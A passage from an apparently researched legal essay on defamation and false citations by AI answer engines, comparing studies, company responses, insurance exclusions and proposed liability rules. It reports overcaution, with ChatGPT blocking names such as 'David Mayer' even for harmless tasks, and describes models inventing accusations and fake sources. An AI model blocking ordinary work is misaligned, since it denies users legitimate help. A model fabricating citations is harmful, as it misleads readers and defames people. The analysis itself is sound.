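*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on research questions that required a long report with citations. Among the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic. But the pages supported only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the claims that cited them. A rule that punished only dead links would therefore miss the larger problem of citing pages that don't support the claims.

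More searching made the reports less faithful to their sources. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from two to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4, and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suspect that the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many pages. If so, a court that treated the number of sources consulted as evidence of care would encourage developers to build systems that make more of these errors.

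The study probably overstates the problem for ordinary answers. The researchers applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, which a human writer might not have intended. A language model also made the judgments, though people reviewed 50 to 100 of them to calibrate it. Xu and colleagues found a much lower rate of unsupported claims, 11%, in Google's short AI Overviews.

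How well the link-checking program tested by Rao and colleagues worked depended on the model using it. GPT-5-nano, a small model, ran the check but kept proposing links that had already failed, in some cases for up to 14 rounds, and 48 invented addresses remained at the end. The program also couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links because of paywalls and blocks on automated visitors. A company could therefore buy a link checker, tell a court that it had done so, and still have a poor system.

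Checking may also reduce the number of citations. GPT-5.1 gave an average of 46 links per question in the researchers' main experiment, but 11 when it had the checker. The two experiments were set up differently, so the checker may not explain the whole drop. Fewer links would be an improvement if the model dropped only bad ones, but readers would lose useful sources if it also dropped good ones that were hard to verify.

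### Truth, support and candour

Liability could reward a company for giving true answers, for citing pages that support its claims, or for being honest about uncertainty. Answers often have some of these qualities without the others. Many AI Overviews give a true answer with a citation that does not support it. If a newspaper wrongly reported a fine and the engine repeated the story accurately, the citation would support the claim even though the claim was false. An engine that writes "We found one anonymous forum post about a fine and nothing from the regulator" is being honest about uncertainty, whether or not the fine exists.

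Defamation law mainly gives developers a reason to make sure accusations are true. A doctor who really was fined cannot win damages, even if the engine credited the wrong newspaper. If the company faces only defamation claims, it can therefore ignore false citations as long as the accusations are true.

A rule aimed only at citations could lead developers to remove them. Suppose a statute imposed a $1 penalty for every citation that does not support its claim. An engine with the 11% rate of unsupported claims that Xu and colleagues reported would owe about 11 cents per cited claim. The company could pay for better checking, or it could remove every link and owe nothing. If it removed the links, the false claims would remain and would be harder for users to discover.

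In Keene v. Google, Judge Durkin reasoned that citations make an answer look like verified fact. That reasoning creates a milder version of this incentive, because a company might conclude that answers without citations are legally safer. That would probably be a mistake, since an accusation without a source can still be defamatory. Companies such as Perplexity also advertise their citations as a reason to use the product, which limits how many they would want to remove.

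A rule that excused any answer carrying a warning would encourage companies to hedge everything. If the engine added "may have" to all one million claims in the worked example, readers could not tell the 980,000 true claims from the 20,000 false ones. Regulators can encourage this too, as Italy's competition authority did when it settled for clearer warnings from DeepSeek.

Warnings are much more informative if they appear only where the engine has a specific reason for doubt. After the program in the example has run, a claim in the doubtful group is about 12 times as likely to be false as one in the rest. Marking only that group would show readers where to be careful without withholding any true claims. But the rule on rumours treats a hedged accusation as an accusation, so existing defamation law may push companies to withhold claims in the cases where a statement of uncertainty would be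 most useful.

### What companies have done under pressure

Google's Overview about the Munich publishers later included a warning not to confuse them with another company, which is close to what a good rule would produce. Companies have mostly responded to other complaints by removing information or access. None of the companies below appears to have published error rates from before and after its change.

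In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT ended conversations when certain names came up. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists Brian Hood, the Australian mayor who had threatened to sue, along with Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. A filter outside the model cut off the reply regardless of the question. Developers who used OpenAI's models directly did not run into it.

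Turley's case closely resembles the doctor's. In 2023 ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley, a law professor, and cited a *Washington Post* article that never existed. Blocking his name prevented ChatGPT from repeating the accusation, but also from discussing anything he had written.

The filter affected other people too. ChatGPT also refused to write "David Mayer", a name that many people share, until OpenAI removed the block, which it blamed on an error in one of its tools. Ars Technica pointed out that a teacher with a pupil of that name could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. A website could also add a blocked name to its pages to stop ChatGPT from reading them.

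Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* describes the blocks as a way to avoid nuisance threats. That fits the worked example, in which blocking a name costs far less than correcting a claim. But OpenAI did not explain the list, and Ars Technica inferred the connection with complaints. Turley had not sued, and said OpenAI had never contacted him. Mark Walters was suing OpenAI at the time, yet ChatGPT would still discuss him. The episode shows that a company can choose to block a name instead of correcting a claim, but not that lawsuits generally lead to blocks.

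In 2025, Google's Gemma model generated false criminal allegations against US senator Marsha Blackburn, with links to fake news articles, according to her office's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025). Blackburn accused Google of defamation in a formal letter. Google responded by removing Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, according to Android Authority's *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025). Google said it had never intended Gemma for factual questions from consumers.

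Developers could still use Gemma in their own products, so the withdrawal reduced the number of people who might see a false accusation but did not make the model more accurate. It is also weak evidence of how developers would respond to liability, because Blackburn sits on the Senate committee that had just questioned a Google representative about Gemma, and few victims of a false answer have that kind of influence.

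In December 2024 the BBC complained that Apple's AI summaries of news alerts had included a false claim that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murdering an insurance executive, had shot himself. According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, Apple's first response came in January, when it promised an update that would label the summaries as written by AI. Critics replied that this was not enough, and Apple then suspended the summaries for all news and entertainment apps. It kept them for other apps but put them in italics.

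Apple's decision shows that publishers can get more than a disclaimer without winning a lawsuit. But the suspension removed accurate summaries along with false ones. Apple also gave up fairly little, because the summaries were an optional feature available only on the latest iPhones. Google would lose far more by suspending AI Overviews, so the same pressure might not have the same effect.

Meta settled a lawsuit that Robby Starbuck filed in April 2025 because its chatbot had allegedly repeated the false claim that he took part in the Capitol riot. Duffy's CNN article *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor* reported that Starbuck would advise Meta on preventing bias in its AI. Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim* adds that the work includes reducing hallucinations. Starbuck declined to say whether Meta had also paid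 him, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Libertarian Guide's *AI Libel Suit by Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Against Meta Settles*.

The settlement shows that a defamation claim can influence a company even if no court rules on it. It is unknown whether Meta's answers became more accurate. Political bias is a different problem from false attribution, and an adviser on bias may do nothing to help a doctor whom the chatbot accuses of faking data. If companies settle mainly with prominent critics, they will have less reason to protect people who cannot attract attention.

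### What insurers have done

Insurance can strengthen the effect of liability if insurers charge less to companies with good source checks, which rewards those companies before anyone sues. If every company pays the same premium, insurance reduces the incentive to check, because the insurer pays for the mistakes. American insurers have increasingly excluded the risk from their policies.

The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) is a standard clause that insurers can add to a business's general liability policy to remove cover for any "personal and advertising injury" that arises out of generative AI. *ISO Makes AI Excludable*, from the newsletter insuranceintel, links this cover to defamation claims. A broader version of the clause also excludes bodily injury and property damage.

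Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports 4,078 state-level records of such AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were already in force. There had been none in mid-2025. The records cover exclusions that insurers are allowed to use, so they don't measure how many customers have one in their policies. In July a lawyer told Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, that insurers were still deciding how broadly to apply them.

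Insurers may have added the exclusions without having paid many claims over false AI answers. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that insurers have little loss history to use in setting a price, and that one AI error can produce thousands of identical claims at once. An answer engine that confuses two doctors could repeat the same false accusation to everyone who asks.

The clause mainly affects businesses that use AI, such as a hospital that puts a chatbot on its website. If the chatbot falsely accuses an outside doctor, the hospital may have to pay any damages itself. It might respond by buying a better tool for checking the chatbot's claims, demanding an indemnity from the AI company or removing the chatbot. A small business might be unable to pay, so the person accused would recover little and the threat of damages would give the business little reason to be careful.

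John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). One source of uncertainty is how much AI has to contribute before a claim "arises out of" it. The standard clause also makes no exception for output that a business has checked, so a hospital that verified every citation would still lose its cover for AI-related defamation.

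## Which legal rule would best reward accurate attribution?

In the worked example, negligence gave the best results because the courts already knew which check a careful company would use. Legal scholars have proposed several ways for real courts, which lack this knowledge, to decide. The most promising rule would be a narrow one that requires a company to check, before its answer engine names a source, that the source exists and supports the sentence. The company would also have to correct errors that get past this check once someone reports them. As of early December 2026, no legislature appears to have adopted such a rule.

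### Acting on complaints and checking quotations

Eugene Volokh's article *Large Libel Models?* (2023) proposes two kinds of liability. The first begins with a complaint. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, a draft of that part of the article, a man called R.R. tells an AI company that its program has invented quotations and a federal prosecution about him. The company adds the false claims to a list, and a separate program checks new answers against the list before users see them. To avoid liability for knowing falsehood, the company only has to take reasonable steps, which don't include retraining the model.

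The law already expects something similar of other businesses. A bookshop can be liable for selling a libellous book once it learns about the libel. In Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton (1989), the Supreme Court upheld a finding of actual malice against a newspaper, partly because nobody at the paper had listened to tapes that might have disproved its story. Volokh would not make companies investigate genuine disputes, such as when an engine accurately reports a credible source's accusation and the accused person denies it.

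Volokh accepts that such a filter would block some harmless sentences and miss some reworded accusations. More seriously, the rule would not help the doctor, who lost the contract before anyone could complain.

Volokh's second proposal, liability for negligent design, could help the doctor. A company would be liable if it left out a reasonable precaution, such as checking that quotations exist. The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* suggests two other precautions. If checking quotations proves infeasible, the program could stop using quotation marks. It could also recheck accusations. When Volokh asked GPT-4 for law professors convicted of crimes, it named one who had supposedly faced plagiarism allegations. It withdrew the claim when asked for details. A company could submit that follow-up question automatically, before the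 user sees the first answer.

The main objection, which Volokh sets out in The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, is cost. Juries may struggle to choose between rival experts, and a company has to pay its lawyers even when it wins. Large companies can afford this, but new competitors may not. Any of them might respond by limiting what their systems write about real people. In a review for Jotwell, John Goldberg argues that too little liability is the more likely danger. A hint of liability for internet providers in 1995 was enough to make Congress pass Section 230, and Goldberg thinks a few defeats in court could lead Congress to protect AI companies too.

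### Judging how companies design their engines

A public figure has to prove what a company's staff knew, which is difficult when nobody read the answer. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley propose dropping that requirement for AI-generated text. A company would be liable only if it had not used standard practices for reducing false statements. A company that followed an agreed list of practices would be guaranteed protection from liability, known as a safe harbour. For example, they suggest that a search engine should not rely on purely generated text when it claims to report what is on the internet.

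They also want courts to consider what the user asked for and how the system produced its answer. If someone asks "What can you tell me about Brian Lee?", an invented robbery is a false statement of fact, but someone who asks for a story about a robbery by Brian Lee knows that the result is fiction. It also matters whether the system composes its own sentences or only copies passages from web pages, though copying doesn't guarantee accuracy. When asked what to do during a seizure, one system that only copied passages returned a medical website's list of things not to do.

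The best argument for a safe harbour is predictability, because a developer that knows what the law requires has less reason to block names or refuse questions. But a fixed list of requirements can go out of date, and a company can follow it badly, for example by pairing a good link checker with a model too weak to use it. People harmed by a company that had followed the list would get no compensation.

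Ayres and Balkin (2024) reach a similar standard in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They start from the principle that replacing a person with a program should not lower a company's duty of care, and they compare a hallucinating model to a defectively designed product. Companies would have to choose training data carefully, test for defamatory output, filter it and keep updating their systems. The firm that trained a model and the firm that built an answer engine on it would each have duties that fit its role. Companies would also have to warn users when the risk is high, but a warning would not excuse careless design.

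Ayres and Balkin's proposal conflicts with New York Times v. Sullivan. They would apply a reasonableness standard even where the law now requires knowledge or recklessness, so a public figure such as Robby Starbuck would no longer have to prove actual malice. Congress could not make that change by itself, because the Supreme Court based the actual malice rule on the Constitution. Private people could benefit without that change, since Gertz already allows states to hold publishers liable for negligence.

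Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, instead propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, drawing on experiments in which autonomous agents persisted in their goals and developed strategies. These factors may suit an agent that carries out a long plan, but they would be less useful for a single false citation, which is weak evidence of any goal. By contrast, an expert can easily identify a missing check.

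### A duty to tell the truth

Defamation law covers only falsehoods that damage a reputation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, are more concerned about "careless speech", their term for confident answers that contain small errors, oversimplifications or misleading references. Each answer does little damage, but together they could gradually degrade public knowledge. The paper found that European law imposes duties of truth on some groups, such as scientists, but not on providers of general chatbots.

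According to the University of Oxford (2024), a proposed new legal duty to minimise careless speech would require companies to be open about their training data and their models' limitations, and to build fact-checking and confidence scores into answers.

This duty would cover errors that nobody can sue over, such as most of the unsupported claims in AI Overviews. It would be hard to enforce because a regulator would have to decide how much carelessness is too much without a measurable loss to go by. The most promising precedent Wachter and colleagues found is the German autocomplete ruling, which required Google to act only after a complaint. They acknowledge that the ruling, which concerned suggestions linking a businessman to fraud and Scientology, might not extend to errors that harm no one's reputation.

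*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) suggests a more measurable standard, under which AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that the AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. The standard would therefore rise as the technology improved. Some institutions would certify AI systems as truthful, and others would rule on disputed statements.

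The standard concerns the truth of a system's statements, not its honesty, defined as stating only what it believes. A regulator that tested honesty would have to find out what a model believes, and a model trained to make profitable false statements might come to believe them. The standard also requires no proof of damage, because tracing the effects of a statement is expensive and many people never learn that an answer deceived them.

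Evans and colleagues worry most about political capture. A body with the power to rule on truth could use that power for censorship or propaganda, so they would aim the rules at egregious falsehoods and allow AI systems to propose unconventional theories. The danger of capture is much smaller for attribution. Officials who rule on whether a policy has worked will face political pressure, but anyone with access to the *Guardian*'s archive can check whether it published a particular article.

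### The free-speech objection

In the United States, any duty of truth must satisfy the First Amendment. *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), from the technology policy think tank TechFreedom, argues that tragedies involving chatbots are no excuse for questioning whether "words strung together are speech". It points out that the Supreme Court has protected even lies about military honours. In that case, United States v. Alvarez (2012), most of the justices rejected the idea that a statement loses all protection just because it is false. A general duty to tell the truth, like the one Wachter and her co-authors propose for Europe, would therefore probably fail in America.

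Volokh agrees that the First Amendment covers AI output. A program has no self to express, but the company behind it is trying to give reliable answers, and the Supreme Court has protected readers' interest in receiving even advertising and foreign propaganda. But Volokh (2024) concludes in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* that AI output is still subject to defamation law, as human writing is.

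Ayres and Balkin go further, arguing that the law excuses some careless speakers because the fear of lawsuits would silence honest ones, but a program has no liberty to lose and feels no fear. However, the company behind the program can fear lawsuits, and its caution can deprive readers of true information. Ayres and Balkin answer that readers' interests do not excuse a speaker who defames a public figure with actual malice. This shows only that those interests add nothing to the protection speakers already have, not that courts can reduce that protection.

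Volokh also points out that a reporter knows whether a story is about a senator or a private doctor and can take extra care with the doctor, but an AI system may not be able to tell reliably. A company worried about negligence claims might then soften its answers about senators as well. Volokh suggests that this might justify new constitutional limits on negligence claims, especially claims based on more than a failure to check quotations or web addresses. A duty to check sources is therefore one of the easiest to defend.

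European legislatures have more freedom, because EU law lets them restrict businesses in the public interest. Wachter and colleagues cite a case in which the EU's top court accepted limits on marketing wine as "easily digestible". They concede that careless speech does not fit easily among the dangers courts have recognised.

### Bills in Congress

The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, a 2023 Senate bill, would have made clear that Section 230 does not cover generative AI. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Even if it had passed, the doctor would have had to prove defamation.

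The AI LEAD Act is still pending. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it on 29 September 2025 to create a federal product liability claim for harm caused by AI systems, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists the grounds for suing a developer as careless design, inadequate instructions or warnings, breach of an express warranty, or a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* explains that individuals and attorneys general would have four years to sue and could sue over harm that occurred before the Act became law.

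The Act would largely settle whether an AI system counts as a product, which courts now decide case by case. How much it would help the doctor depends on whether it treats a damaged reputation as harm. It would also restrict unfair liability waivers, but this would mainly help users, since the doctor never waived anything. BillTrack50's *AI LEAD Act* shows that the bill went to committee on the day the senators introduced it, and lists no later step. The bill appears not to have advanced by early December 2026, and will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

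A 2025 article in the journal of the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, proposes adding a complaints rule to Section 230. A company would lose its protection only if several conditions were met, including that a false answer caused concrete harm and that the company failed to act within a reasonable time after adequate notice. Companies could probably comply at modest cost, but the doctor could not recover for a contract lost before the complaint.

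### Checking a source before naming it

The narrow duty would require the company to check that the source exists, that any quoted words appear in it, and that it supports the sentence that cites it.

Invented articles are the easiest to catch. A search of the *Guardian*'s archive would have shown that it never published the article about Tom Bagley that Command attributed to it. Such a search would produce some false alarms when publishers move pages or block automated visitors. It would also miss the real *New York Post* article with five extra paragraphs, unless the company also compared the text.

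**Invented and altered quotations** are nearly as easy to detect. A text search would catch a made-up confession, and would also flag Perplexity's rewording of Sharon Graham's remark, which defamation law would excuse. It would wrongly flag accurate translations and miss genuine words taken out of context, as in Price v. Stossel. A company could also avoid the search by removing the quotation marks and having the engine paraphrase the confession, so the company would still need to check that the source supports the claim.

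**False accusations credited to a real source** usually pass the first two steps, because the source exists and the engine may not quote it. The third step would catch the doctor's case, since the newspaper never reported a fine. It should also have caught the claims about James Keene, because the Wikipedia page contained none of them. But if a regulator had fined another doctor with the same name, a page about that fine would seem to support the sentence, so the company would need to compare details such as the doctors' workplaces. The check would also pass a false story that the newspaper really had published, but then the attribution is correct and the doctor can sue the newspaper.

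**Misreported documents** are the hardest to catch. In the Grybniak suits, a checking program would have had to detect that an AI answer presented an allegation as a finding. Developers could test for this by comparing terms such as "alleged" and "found liable" in the answer and the source. Errors in the order of events, like ChatGPT's mistake about the police investigation in Peter Sullivan's case, would need a closer reading.

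The duty must also specify what happens when a check fails, so that companies cannot comply by deleting only the citation. For a damaging claim about a named person, the engine should also remove the claim unless it finds another source that supports it. Applying that rule to every claim would remove far too much, since an unsupported claim may still be true.

Companies should also have to keep a copy of the passage the engine relied on. The doctor could then find out in a lawsuit whether the company had made the check, and a careful company could prove that it had.

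### How the rules compare

| Rule | Can companies comply at reasonable cost? | Does the doctor get a remedy? | Does true information stay available? | Does a disclaimer protect the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on complaints | Usually | Only if the claim reappears after a complaint | Less so if companies block names | No |
| Safe harbour for standard practices | Yes, if the list is clear | Only if the company did not follow the list | Mostly | Only as one item on the list |
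| Reasonable design | Depends on what courts require | Yes, if the design was careless | Less so if courts require heavy filtering | Not if the design was careless |
| Minimise careless speech | Uncertain, because the duty is so broad | Only with a separate right to damages | Probably | Not by itself |
| Avoid negligent falsehoods | Yes, if the standard matches current technology | Only with a separate right to damages | At risk if politicians control the regulator | No, if the statement itself is false |
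| Check before citing | Yes for links and quotations, less certain for paraphrases | Yes, if the company skipped a check that would have caught the error | Mostly, if limited to damaging claims | No |

Checking before citing does best on these tests, but it does not cover accusations that an engine makes without naming a source, so ordinary negligence law would still have to deal with those. A complaints rule would help with mistaken identity and misreported documents, where a person can often see quickly what the program missed.

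The complaints rule should discourage companies from blocking names instead of correcting claims. The law could treat a block as temporary and give the company a fixed time to correct the claim. Companies would probably resist this, since blocking a name is usually cheaper than correcting a claim.

American courts could adopt the duty to check without a new statute, by treating a missing check as negligence when a private person sues for defamation. A law that punished all bad citations, including those attached to true and harmless statements, would be much harder to reconcile with Alvarez. In Europe, data protection authorities could treat the check as one of the "reasonable steps" that the GDPR already requires. Neither approach would help the newspaper much, and it would still need trademark law or a new right to have false attributions corrected.
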